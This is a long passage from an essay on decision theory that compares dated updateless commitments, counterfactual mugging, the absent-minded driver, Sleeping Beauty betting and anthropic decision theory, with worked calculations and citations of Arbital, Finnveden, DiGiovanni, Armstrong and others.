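According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the cutoff depends on whether the predictor's knowledge is causally downstream of the moment when the CDT agent wrote the new code, so clock time is only a rough guide. A scan of the agent taken at 6:00 still counts as early even if no one reads it until noon. Any further agents that the successor creates will keep the same cutoff.

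She can therefore still be blackmailed by someone who scanned her before 7:00 and uses the scan to decide whether to threaten her. As she sees it at 7:00, nothing she does can affect whether the threat comes. Binding herself to refuse would only ensure that she suffers the harm if she is threatened, so her successor gives in whenever paying is better than suffering the harm.

An agent who rewrites herself in this way needn't know which problems lie ahead. A commenter on the forum post *in defense of anthropically updating edt* argues that she should change her whole theory instead of binding herself to particular acts, because her future self may have more computing power and be better at working out what the best policy requires. She should therefore change only the standpoint and leave the details to that self. The commenter infers that most later agents will descend from agents who did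 this or who were updateless from the beginning.

### Three dated versions of the mugging

Suppose that at *t* the agent can bind herself to pay in a counterfactual mugging with the usual stakes, and that she will refuse to pay unless she does so. The table gives the value of binding herself relative to not binding herself.

| Situation at *t* | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor has yet to examine her, and she doesn't know how the coin fell | $450 | $450 |
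| The predictor has already examined her, and she doesn't know how the coin fell | −$50 | $450 |
| She already knows that the coin fell heads | −$100 | −$100 |

In the first version, her commitment causes the predictor to expect payment and is also evidence that the predictor will expect it, so both theories give the full $450.

In the second version, the prediction is already fixed. Suppose a follower of CDT has credence *q* that the predictor expects her to pay. She has a ½ × *q* chance of receiving $1,000 whether or not she commits, and committing adds only a ½ chance of losing $100. A follower of EDT reasons that a reliable predictor will have foreseen her commitment, so making it is strong evidence that she will receive the money after tails. If she already knew the prediction, committing would give her no new evidence about the money and would be worth −$50 to her, as it is to the follower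 of CDT.

In the third version, she has ruled out the possibility in which she could have won anything. It makes no difference when the predictor examined her or which of the two theories she follows.

Suppose that the predictor has yet to examine her, but she has heard a rumour that the coin fell heads, which raises her credence in heads to *h*. The expected value of committing is then $1,000 × (1 − *h*) − $100 × *h*, which is positive as long as *h* is below 10/11, or about 91%. At 90% she would still commit, for an expected gain of $10. At 95% she wouldn't, because committing would cost her $45 on average. A rumour that reaches her just before *t* can therefore permanently settle what she does, but one that arrives just after *t* doesn't change how she judges the deal, because she still uses the chances she assigned at *t*.

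Parfit's Hitchhiker, which Arbital also discusses, has the same structure without the coin. A traveller is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies will take her to town only if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival, and nobody can enforce the promise. Under both CDT and EDT, she should rewrite herself into someone who pays if she can do so while still in the desert, but she should keep her money if she gains that ability only after reaching town.

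### What an EDT agent would turn into

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that a follower of EDT wouldn't become quite what the table suggests, which is an updateless follower of EDT with a prior dated *t*.

In his main example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each parent can deploy either a program that always keeps its dollar or an updateless EDT program. Two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike, and Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy one. If she deploys the updateless program, it will pay, because its paying is evidence that Bob's successor pays too. By its calculation, paying is worth about ½ × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice's choice of successor gives her no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do. She therefore expects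 the updateless program to cost her $1 with no benefit, so she deploys the program that always keeps its dollar.

Alice and the updateless program judge the options by the same beliefs, but the program considers what its own act would indicate, while Alice considers what her choice of successor indicates. In the general scheme, P(*o* | π, *g*) has to be the probability of an outcome given that the *parent* chooses π for her successor. So for an evidential agent, the date fixes both what she knew and what her choice at that time was evidence for.

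Finnveden sets aside cases in which agents predict one another, so his argument doesn't cover the mugging directly. It also doesn't affect the $450 in the second version, because there the predictor foresees the parent's commitment itself.

The son of EDT can still use new evidence about its parent's situation. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a cheap test will show how strongly their choices are correlated. If Alice's paying makes Bob's paying 50 percentage points more likely, her payment is worth $1.50 to her, so she should pay. If the difference is only 10 points, her payment is worth $0.30, so she shouldn't. She would want her successor to run the test and act on the result. But Finnveden warns against taking a parent's actual choice as given when estimating such correlations. Once that choice is fixed, nobody else's choice can change its probability,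 so every correlation with it seems to vanish.

In the discussion under *in defense of open minded udt*, Finnveden suggested that even an agent that already follows updateless EDT would not give its successor exactly the same theory, since the successor's decision may correlate with things that the agent's own decision does not. Abram Demski, who researches updateless theories, replied that one could rule this out by assuming that an act has the same correlations as an earlier decision to enforce it. Finnveden agreed that this would probably answer his counterexample but thought it a big assumption. A human who programs an AI to take a certain action presumably correlates mostly with other humans, while the AI, if it becomes a superintelligence and decides for itself a thousand years later, presumably correlates mostly with other superintelligences.

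### Agents who differ only in their dates

Suppose Ann and Beth have the same memories and aims, but Ann rewrote herself at 7:00 and Beth at 9:00. A predictor scanned them both at 8:00. At noon it tosses a coin for each, both coins land heads, and it asks each for $100. If they both originally followed CDT, Ann pays and Beth refuses. If they both originally followed EDT, they both pay. If the predictor had instead tossed the coins at 8:00 and told them the results immediately, Ann would pay and Beth would refuse whichever theory they started from.

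Nothing that happens later will resolve their disagreement, because neither will ever revise her prior. They can agree about a predictor who first examines them at 10:00 and then tosses a coin, if nothing they learned between 7:00 and 9:00 is relevant to the case. They will still disagree about deals that began in those two hours, no matter how much later the predictor asks for the money. If Beth forgets when she rewrote herself, she may not know what she should do under her own theory.

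An earlier date can make an agent less willing to pay. In Arbital's Termites Dilemma, an honest and accurate predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building that either the building has termites, which would cost $1 million to deal with, or the predictor predicted that the owner would send $1,000, but not both. If the owner follows EDT and her date falls after the letter arrives, she sends the money, because sending it is evidence that there are no termites. If her date falls before the letter, she refuses, because her policy is no evidence about termites, and a policy of paying would only lead the predictor to send her such letters when the building has none.

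### Is the date arbitrary?

Arbital complains that the moment when the son of CDT came into being has "magical significance". For example, brain scans from 6:00 and 8:00 may lead to the same prediction and payoffs, yet the agent takes both boxes in one case and one box in the other. Arbital's introduction compares departures from a simple principle of rational choice to a theory of evidence under which we should reason normally about everything except Fred from accounting, whom we should always believe.

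A defender can reply that *t* is the time when the agent could first choose. Before 7:00 she couldn't rewrite herself, so she had nothing to decide. The philosopher James Joyce defends two-boxing similarly, in a passage that Arbital quotes. His character Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000. She can admit that she would have been better off as the type of person for whom the predictor leaves a million, but that is a wish for better options and doesn't show that she chose badly among the options she had. In the same way, the son of CDT can wish that its parent had been able to rewrite herself at 5:00.

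This explains why an agent who rewrites herself at 7:00 draws the line there. It is less useful for a theory of rational choice, because the date may depend on an accident, such as when somebody gave her access to her own code. "When she could first choose" is also ambiguous, since she may have had access at 7:00 but not thought of using it until 9:00. The forum post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers dating an agent's commitments from her creation, or from shortly afterwards, when she knows the basic facts about her universe. It says she wouldn't simply make the commitments then because no agent can think through every possible commitment at birth. But then she could not in practice have chosen at that date, so the defender's reply no longer supports using it.

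Part of the charge applies only to CDT, because the difference between early and late scans comes from CDT's assumption that an agent should consider only what her choice causes. Logical decision theorists reject that assumption. Arbital cites Gary Drescher's observation that by raising a hand today, a person settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to that hand going up. An agent who counts such connections can treat both scans alike. She still needs a date if she wants to keep some of her knowledge in her prior, and she must explain why coin tosses she heard about before that date should count differently from those she heard about later.

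### The pull towards an earlier date

Suppose Beth learned at 8:00 that her coin fell heads. At 9:00 she sees that, an hour before the toss, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay, because the policy was then worth $450 by her own credences. This seems a reason to move her date back to 7:00. The same reasoning, applied to whatever she had learned by 7:00, would move it back again, with no obvious stopping place. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, the strongest view is that the date should be as early as possible, even before the agent exists, since other agents may have studied her code when deciding whether to create her. She would then judge policies knowing only what pure reason can establish about the universe, which is close to judging them by the ur-priors that Meacham prefers.

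The post regards this as dangerous because a mistake in the prior may then never be corrected. The earlier case of the anti-mugger, who rewards people for refusing the mugger, illustrates the danger. Suppose that on Monday the agent thinks she is equally likely to meet either of them. On Tuesday morning she learns that she will meet the mugger, who examines her that evening, and on Wednesday she learns that the coin fell heads. She pays if her chosen date is Tuesday morning, after the news, but not if it is Monday or Wednesday. Moving the date back from Wednesday to Tuesday lets her profit on average from the mugger's offer, but moving it further back to Monday loses that profit.

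The post presents the son of EDT as a possible solution, because its prior includes everything the agent knows when she rewrites herself, including any mathematics she has worked out by then. It should do about as well as a fully updateless agent, except in cases that reach back to around the time of its creation. However, an agent who can rewrite herself from the moment she exists may do so while she knows almost nothing, and she would then have most of the problems that come with choosing a very early date. The post proposes keeping a newborn agent from modifying herself unless somebody can safely undo the changes and restart her.

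Beth has no reason at 9:00 to move her date back. She knows that her coin fell heads, so adopting the earlier date would commit her to paying $100 for nothing. The $450 value of paying was calculated from credences she no longer has. EDT gives her no reason either, because her choice is no longer evidence about anything that happens after tails. She might still have a forward-looking reason to pay when she already knows how the coin fell. If another predictor will examine her tomorrow and give $1,000 to anyone who pays today's mugger, she should pay, but CDT and EDT both recommend that from her standpoint at 9:00, without the earlier date.

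The same argument counts against the dated position for agents who never rewrote themselves. Suppose Carol could have rewritten herself at 9:00 but didn't, and at noon she learns that a coin tossed at 11:00 landed heads. If she still follows CDT or EDT, she has no more reason to adopt 9:00 as her date than Beth had to adopt 7:00.

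## Updateless about where one is, updating on what the world is like

The dated theories sort information by when the agent received it. One could instead sort it by subject. Some of what an agent learns is about the world, such as how a coin fell. The rest is *self-locating information*, about which person or copy in that world she is and what time it is. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) uses the philosophical terms *de dicto* for hypotheses about the objective world and *de se* for hypotheses about one's place in it. An agent could update on facts about the world but not on facts about her own place in it.

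Self-locating information is hard to handle even in the theory of belief. Conditionalization only rules possibilities out, but an agent who is certain at noon that it is noon has to be certain a minute later that it is 12:01, a possibility she had ruled out.

The same evidence can also occur more than once in a single world. The earlier proof that updateful and updateless agents act alike in ordinary problems relied on the assumption that an agent's payoff after receiving some evidence depends on a single act. If an agent has the same evidence twice, her policy makes her do the same thing both times. Updateful and updateless agents can then act differently even when nobody is predicting what they do.

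### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

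If he has to choose between always exiting and always continuing, he should plan to continue, which is worth 1. But when he follows this plan and reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he knew all along that he would reach an intersection.

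He can do better by leaving the matter to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when 4 − 6*p* = 0, so he should continue with probability 2/3, which gives him 4/3 on average.

The conflict remains. A driver with this plan always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds as often, so when he finds himself at an intersection, his credence that it is the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he holds that credence fixed and reconsiders *p*. At the first intersection, a plan is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. At the second, he gets 4 if he exits and 1 if he continues, which is worth 4 − 3*p* on average. He therefore wants to maximise

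0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. By the calculation he made in the bar, that plan is worth only 1.

He won't be satisfied with 1/3 either. If he plans on 1/3, his credence that he is at the first intersection should be 3/4, and the best *p* becomes 1/2. If he keeps revising, he approaches *p* = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the bar. He would then exit with probability 5/9, the figure Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) give in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* for a variant by Bart Lipman.

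Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their analysis, the driver can choose only what to do at his current intersection and should treat his action at the other one as given. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3. If he is at the first intersection, continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and if he is at the second, it is worth 1. The probability that he is at the first is 0.6, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan, and 2/3 is the only probability for which this is true.

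Under this solution, his credences about the trip can change when he reaches an intersection. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues defend such changes with the example of a car that exits at each of two intersections with probability 1/2. At the start, the chance that it passes both is 1/4. A passenger who is at an intersection but can't tell which should have credence 2/3 that it is the first. His credence that the car will pass both is then 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, even though he always knew that he would reach an intersection.

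Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that decision problems should be described so that no path contains two decisions the agent can't tell apart, and that the paradox then disappears.

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* compares the case to Newcomb's problem, because the driver's two decisions are correlated, though only through his bad memory. On this view, two ways of reasoning lead him back to his plan. He can keep his credence of 0.6 and treat the other decision as fixed, as a follower of CDT would. Or he can assume that he will choose the same *p* at both intersections, as a follower of EDT would, and ignore which one he is at, so that he maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² again. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver gets 1/3 because he assumes he will choose the same *p* at both intersections but also weights the outcomes by his credence about where he is.

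### Sleeping Beauty's ticket

The same two routes exist in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where the numbers are easier to follow. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. After tails, they also give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) turns this into a decision problem by asking how much she should pay, at each waking, for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin fell tails.

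Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed tails. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* say 2/3, and so 1/3 for heads, because she could be in any of three indistinguishable wakings, two of which follow tails. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, argues that everyone should be a thirder, by analogy with a case in which she has a lucid dream each day.

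On Sunday, Beauty can choose a policy without settling this dispute. If she buys at price *x*, she gains 2(1 − *x*) after tails, because she buys two tickets, and loses *x* after heads. The policy is worth

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3.

Suppose she decides when she wakes, and her credence in tails is *t*. If she follows CDT, she considers only the ticket in front of her, because buying it doesn't cause her to buy another. Its expected value is *t*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *t*)*x* = *t* − *x*, so she buys if *x* is below *t*. If she follows EDT, she reasons that after tails she will do the same at both wakings, so the expected value of buying is 2*t*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *t*)*x*. She therefore buys if *x* is below 2*t*/(1 + *t*).

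| Credence in tails on waking | Buys below, under CDT | Buys below, under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

CDT with a credence of 2/3 and EDT with a credence of 1/2 are the two combinations that agree with Sunday's policy. A follower of EDT with a credence of 2/3 pays too much because she counts the second waking twice. The second waking raises her credence in tails and also doubles what she expects to win after tails. She buys at a price of 0.75, although by Sunday's calculation she loses 0.125 on average.

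A follower of CDT with a credence of 1/2 makes the opposite mistake. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a bet that wins Beauty $60 after heads and loses her a total of $80 over two wakings after tails. If her credence in heads is 1/2, EDT values the bet at −$10, so she declines it. Under CDT, she counts only the $40 she would lose at the present waking, so accepting looks $10 better than declining. Schwarz nevertheless rejects EDT.

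Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, considers *additive* games, where the agent's total payoff is the sum of what she earns at each waking. He proves that in these games thirders who follow CDT always get the highest expected payoff, as calculated on Sunday, while halfers who follow CDT sometimes don't. He doubts that this settles what Beauty should believe, because in other games an agent may act oddly for reasons unrelated to her beliefs.

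Researchers have also proposed an equilibrium concept for each of the two combinations that agree with Sunday's policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) examines how hard such equilibria are to compute, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines such concepts further. Being an equilibrium is a weaker standard than being the best policy. Suppose Beauty will certainly wake on both days and must press A or B each time. She gets $3 if she presses A twice, $1 if she presses B twice, and nothing otherwise. If she follows CDT and expects to press B on the other day, she presses B today and ends up with $1. If she follows EDT and assumes she will press the same button on both days, she presses A.

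### Two more cases of double counting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects to combining EDT with self-locating updates. *in defense of anthropically updating edt* quotes his example, in which he can bet on a mathematical statement he initially gives a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time says it is true. He thinks it obvious that he should now bet as if the chance were 99%, and that betting at 99.9% odds would be very bad.

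A follower of EDT could accept such a bet if, for example, there were 100 copies of her, each with a separate calculator. If the statement is true, about 99 copies see "true", and if it is false, about one does. A thirder who sees "true" therefore puts the odds that the statement is true at 99 to 1. She also reasons that every copy who sees "true" will make the same bet, so 99 copies win if the statement is true and only one loses if it is false. If she cares about the copies' total winnings, she bets as if the odds were 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1. If she had left her credence at 50%, the number of copies alone would have led her to bet at the correct odds of 99 to 1.

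Ray Briggs showed that double counting can also lead to a sure loss. In one version, Beauty can make a bet on Sunday that wins $17 after heads and loses $14 after tails. Its expected value is $1.50, so she accepts. At each waking she can make another bet that loses $19 after heads and wins $6 after tails. If she follows EDT with a credence of 2/3 in tails, she counts the $6 win from both tails wakings and values this bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, so she accepts it too. After heads she has won $17 and lost $19, and after tails she has lost $14 and won $6 twice, so she loses $2 either way.

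The waking bet is worth −$3.50 to her under EDT with a credence of 1/2, and about −$2.33 under CDT with a credence of 2/3. In both cases she declines it and avoids the certain loss.

### The hybrid rule

These results suggest a partially updateless rule for followers of EDT. The agent conditions on what the world is like, including the fact that someone in it has exactly her evidence, but not on which of the people with that evidence she is. In the general scheme, *g* is the statement "someone has evidence *e*", so she rules out only the worlds where nobody has that evidence.

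As a rule for forming beliefs, this is what the post calls the *Self-Sampling Assumption* with a minimal reference class. The agent multiplies her credence in each world by 1 if at least one observer there has her evidence, and by 0 if none does. Under the main rivals, the multiplier also depends on how many observers have her evidence. It is the number of such observers under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, the thirder's rule, and the proportion of observers who have her evidence under the Self-Sampling Assumption with a larger reference class.

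In the driver's case, someone reaches an intersection whatever he plans, so *g* rules out nothing and he continues with probability 2/3. Someone wakes after both heads and tails, so Beauty keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 and pays up to 2/3 for the ticket. If the researchers tell her that it is Monday, her credence stays at 1/2, because someone is told this after either result. Some other halfers would then raise their credence in heads to 2/3, because they think that being awake on Monday was certain after heads and only half likely after tails.

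The hybrid agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because she updates on the result of the toss, which is a fact about the world. If the coin landed heads and nobody else is in a similar position, no one in a tails world has her evidence. She likewise takes both transparent boxes, because when she sees the million, she conditions on its being there.

The rule therefore separates two motives for being updateless. The hybrid agent will give something up for people who share her evidence or occupy another position in her own world, but not for people in a world she has ruled out. She therefore doesn't pay the mugger, which answers the common complaint that everyone who gains from paying belongs to a world that doesn't exist.

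### The case for updating anyway

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that a follower of EDT may use the Self-Indication Assumption or the Self-Sampling Assumption with a large reference class, and accept the odd bets that result. He points out that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and will commit to making only the first. If she can't, he thinks she should consider, when she wakes, both how likely each world is and how much her decision determines in each. He sees no reason to ignore either consideration just because both depend on the number of wakings.

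He cites the philosopher Brian Hedden in support, who defends time-slice rationality. On Hedden's view, Beauty's certain loss doesn't show that any of her decisions was irrational.

A commenter on the post compares combining the Self-Indication Assumption with EDT to following two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but someone who follows both adds red twice and doesn't get purple. Likewise, one can account for Beauty's second waking in the probabilities or in the payoffs, but not in both. DiGiovanni replies that the Self-Indication Assumption is a theory of what to believe and EDT a theory of what to do, so they aren't two recipes for the same thing. That is true, but it doesn't explain why anyone should want the bets that result from combining them.

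DiGiovanni has a better argument about belief. If followers of EDT should be halfers and followers of CDT should be thirders, then someone unsure which decision theory is right would have to adjust her opinion about a coin to match her opinion about decision theory. She might also have to adjust it to how much she cares about other people. He finds this bizarrely ad hoc, and thinks anthropic beliefs need epistemic reasons. For example, someone who thinks she was more likely to exist in a world with more observers has a reason to accept the Self-Indication Assumption.

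That assumption has its own problems. Armstrong recounts a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the Self-Indication Assumption already favours the larger universe by a trillion trillion to one. Carlsmith, who defends the assumption, says we should consider accepting this result.

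The hybrid rule can avoid this dispute if it applies only to choices, not beliefs. Beauty could believe that tails has a probability of 2/3 and still compare policies using a probability of 1/2, just as a fully updateless agent can believe that she has lost the coin toss and still pay. DiGiovanni himself says that it makes no difference to an updateless follower of EDT which anthropic beliefs she has. But then a defender of the hybrid can't justify the probabilities used to compare policies by saying that they are Beauty's real credences, and needs some other reason.

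DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to count observers doesn't always protect a follower of EDT. As he understands a proof by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, her choices match the policy that would have been best to choose in advance if she cares about other agents' payoffs as much as her own and they act as she does exactly when they share her evidence. He cites a case of Conitzer's in which agents plausibly make the same decision on different evidence, and the agent can again suffer a sure loss.

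A version of Sleeping Beauty with coloured rooms shows how this can go wrong. After tails, the researchers wake her once in a red room and once in a blue room, in random order. After heads, they wake her once, in one of the two rooms chosen at random. Suppose she wakes and sees red. The probability that someone sees red is 1 after tails and 1/2 after heads, so conditioning on "someone sees red" raises her credence in tails to 2/3. If she also assumes that she would make the same decision in a blue room, she pays up to 4/5, which brings back the double counting.

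The full hybrid rule gives a better answer because it lets her choose separately for each colour. Given that someone sees red, buying only in the red room is worth 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x*, so she pays up to 2/3. But the policy she ranks highest also includes buying in a blue room at any price below 1, because she thinks a blue waking can only follow tails. She won't do that when she is actually in a blue room, because she will then condition on someone's seeing blue. She therefore has to rank policies as though she would follow them in full, while knowing that she won't. A fully updateless agent pays up to 2/3 in either room and avoids this problem. The problem also arises outside experiments with coloured rooms, because real wakings always differ in some small detail, such as a noise outside.

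### Large universes and simulated agents

The line between self-locating and worldly facts depends on how much the world contains. Suppose the universe is so large that the same mugging happens a million times, each with a separate coin, and about half the coins land heads. An agent who learns that hers landed heads learns almost nothing about the universe, because someone was practically certain to see heads. She learns only that she is in one of the muggings where the coin landed heads. Under the hybrid rule, she does not update on that information, so she pays.

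She may pay even if she thinks that such a universe is very unlikely. If it exists, a policy of paying is worth $450 × 1,000,000 in total. If hers is the only mugging, it costs her $100. An agent who cares about the total should therefore pay if her credence in the large universe, after conditioning, is above about one in 4.5 million. If she cares about the average per mugging, it needs to be above 2/11, or about 18%. Someone deciding whether to hand over $100 would thus need to consult a cosmologist. (A logical coin would make no difference here, because a digit of pi is the same everywhere.)

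Quantum mechanics raises a similar problem. On the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin lands both ways, in different branches of the same universe. The result then tells the hybrid agent only which branch she is in, so she pays. If physicists showed that there is only one branch, she would refuse.

The predictor's methods can matter as much as the size of the universe. Suppose it predicts whether she would pay by running a simulation so detailed that the simulated agent has all of her evidence, including the news that the coin landed heads, and it does this even when the real coin landed tails. If the simulated agent counts as someone, then a person with her evidence exists after either result, and the hybrid agent pays. If an equally accurate predictor uses a questionnaire instead, she refuses. The same reasoning applies to the transparent boxes if the predictor simulates her seeing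 the million before it decides whether to put it there. Arbital's complaint about how the son of CDT treats early and late brain scans applies here too.

A defender could accept these results. If the tails case is real, the people who gain there are real too, and the agent has a reason to pay that she would otherwise lack. This reply is coherent, but it means the hybrid is a distinct position only in a small enough world. In a universe where every possible observation occurs somewhere, *g* rules out nothing, and the hybrid agent becomes updateless about everything she observes.

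### Anthropic decision theory and selfish values

So far Beauty has cared about her total winnings. Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* shows how much depends on this. He calls it the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. It assigns no probabilities to being one copy or another, so the agent uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, her preferences, and what she knows about how her decisions relate to those of other agents.

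For identical copies, Armstrong begins with the principle that an agent can commit her later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share her preferences. Beauty can therefore decide on Sunday how much her later selves will pay for the ticket. In another version, nobody exists on Sunday, and the experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails. Armstrong argues that how the problem came about shouldn't affect the decision, so the people created should pay what they would have paid if they had been copies of an earlier Beauty.

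Agents who aren't identical also need what Armstrong calls a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on two agents' joint decisions that comes true if both believe it. For example, two similar agents who both believe they will decide alike will do so, but if they believe they will decide differently, they will still reason in the same way, reach the same decision and so be wrong. Followers of anthropic decision theory accept such a linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximise expected utility given the linking.

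The most Beauty will pay for the ticket now depends on what she values. If she cares about the total, she pays up to 2/3, as before. If she cares about the average across her wakings, buying is worth ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, so she pays only up to 1/2. If she averages over other people as well, the limit rises with their number. It is about 0.64 with eight others and approaches 2/3 with a very large population. These agents bet like thirders or halfers, but their bets differ only because they value different things.

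Selfishness is ambiguous here. Suppose that after heads the experimenters create either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and after tails they create both. The two have identical minds. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores the case in which only Snow White exists, so the ticket is worth −¼*x* + ½(1 − *x*) to her and she pays up to 2/3. If she also identifies with whoever exists after heads, it is worth −½*x* + ½(1 − *x*) and she pays up to 1/2. These results also rely on Armstrong's assumption that agents with the same linked options and payoffs should decide alike. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object.

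The hybrid rule has a more basic problem with selfish agents. Suppose a predictor makes two copies of someone, puts them in numbered rooms and tells each her number. It asks the woman in room 1 for $100, and gives $1,000 to the woman in room 2 if it predicted that the other woman would pay. Both rooms are occupied whatever happens, so learning that she is in room 1 gives a woman only self-locating information. If the woman in room 1 cares equally about both of them, paying yields a net gain of $900 and the hybrid rule gives a sensible answer. If she cares only about herself, she loses $100 and gains nothing. A selfish agent wants to know which person she is before she decides, but the rule does not let her use that information.

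Wei Dai's *indexical values*, which he thinks humans seem to have, are of this kind. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he adds that such values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them may want to get rid of them. Before the copying, the woman expects to become both occupants and would like each to help the other, but afterwards the one in room 1 would rather keep her money. Dai also notes that on the updateless view, rival approaches to anthropic reasoning are different preferences, much as in Armstrong's examples. He asks whether this is right and, if so, where those preferences come from.

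Dai raised a related puzzle in the comments on DiGiovanni's post. If most agents modify themselves to stop updating and to lose their indexical values, almost nobody will update anthropically, which seems strange if updating is correct. DiGiovanni didn't find this strange because, unlike those agents, he has no predecessor who bound him. Dai answered that someone who had decided in favour of updatelessness might see it as an accident that their fifteen-year-old self never resolved to be updateless, and act as if they had. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct from his present perspective. Dai remains unsure whether people should freeze their selfish values as they are now, rewind them to an earlier state, or, because they value having a decision theory that isn't too alien, keep one that looks irrational.

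## Judging a policy by what the predictor or counterparty knew

When the mugger asks for money, the agent's answer matters to the predictor that rewards her and to the possible self who collects the reward. Two further proposals use these parties' knowledge to determine what she should update on. Under the *shared-knowledge rule*, which Nesov suggested in the comments under Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), the agent sets aside only the knowledge that she doesn't share with the counterparts she has to coordinate with. Under the *predictor's-information rule*, she ranks policies using the information the predictor had when it fixed its offer.

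### How the rules work

In counterfactual mugging, the agent who sees heads has one counterpart, the self who would have seen tails. They know the same stakes and odds, and differ only in which way they saw the coin fall. The agent first ignores the coin result and reasons only from what they both know. She and her counterpart therefore reach the same joint policy, which is to pay after heads, because it is worth $450 in expectation. She then takes into account that the coin fell heads, so she pays.

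Nesov contrasts this with looking for a past moment when she could have committed herself. There may be no moment early enough, and she would have had to plan for every contingency. Under his rule she uses whatever she and her counterpart both know now, which may include things neither could have known before the toss. Suppose that, whichever way the coin fell, she reads in the next morning's paper that the predictor can afford to pay only $50. Paying is now worth ½ × $50 − ½ × $100 = −$25, so she refuses. An agent judging from an earlier standpoint could also refuse, but only if her policy already provided for this news.

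In the general scheme, *g* is the knowledge she shares with all her counterparts, so it shrinks as they become more varied. Nesov's limiting case is a group that includes every updateless agent. Its members share only what pure reasoning can establish, so the rule amounts to full updatelessness.

An agent following the predictor's-information rule works out when the predictor settled its terms and which of the facts she now knows the predictor also knew then. She conditions her prior on those facts alone, finds the best policy, and takes the action it prescribes given everything she now knows. She pays if the predictor settled its terms before tossing the coin, but refuses if it saw the result before deciding to make an offer, because *g* then includes the result.

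The moment has to be early enough. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor already knew its own prediction when it filled the box. If *g* included that prediction, the agent would take both boxes. She takes one box only if *g* stops after the predictor has chosen its terms but before it has made a prediction, and then she must also take the box with the bomb in Bomb.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), a post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, contains the best argument for a rule of this kind. A mugger will generate a bit. If it is 0, the mugger asks for $1, and if it is 1, the mugger gives $2 to anyone who would have paid. An auxiliary bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, matches the main bit 75% of the time. The agent may look at the auxiliary bit before choosing a policy. If she ignores it and always pays, she expects ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. If she looks, and is willing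 to pay only when it is 1, she expects ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625, so she should look.

This works only if the predictor keeps the auxiliary bit at its real value when it considers what she would have done had the main bit been 0. If it imagines the auxiliary bit as 0 too, an agent who refuses whenever that bit is 0 never receives the $2. She still pays $1 in the one case in eight where the auxiliary bit is really 1 and the main bit is 0, so looking first costs her 12.5 cents on average. The post concludes that an agent should update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical before choosing a policy. The proof is the familiar argument that free information can't lower expected value because the agent can always ignore it, applied to policies instead of acts.

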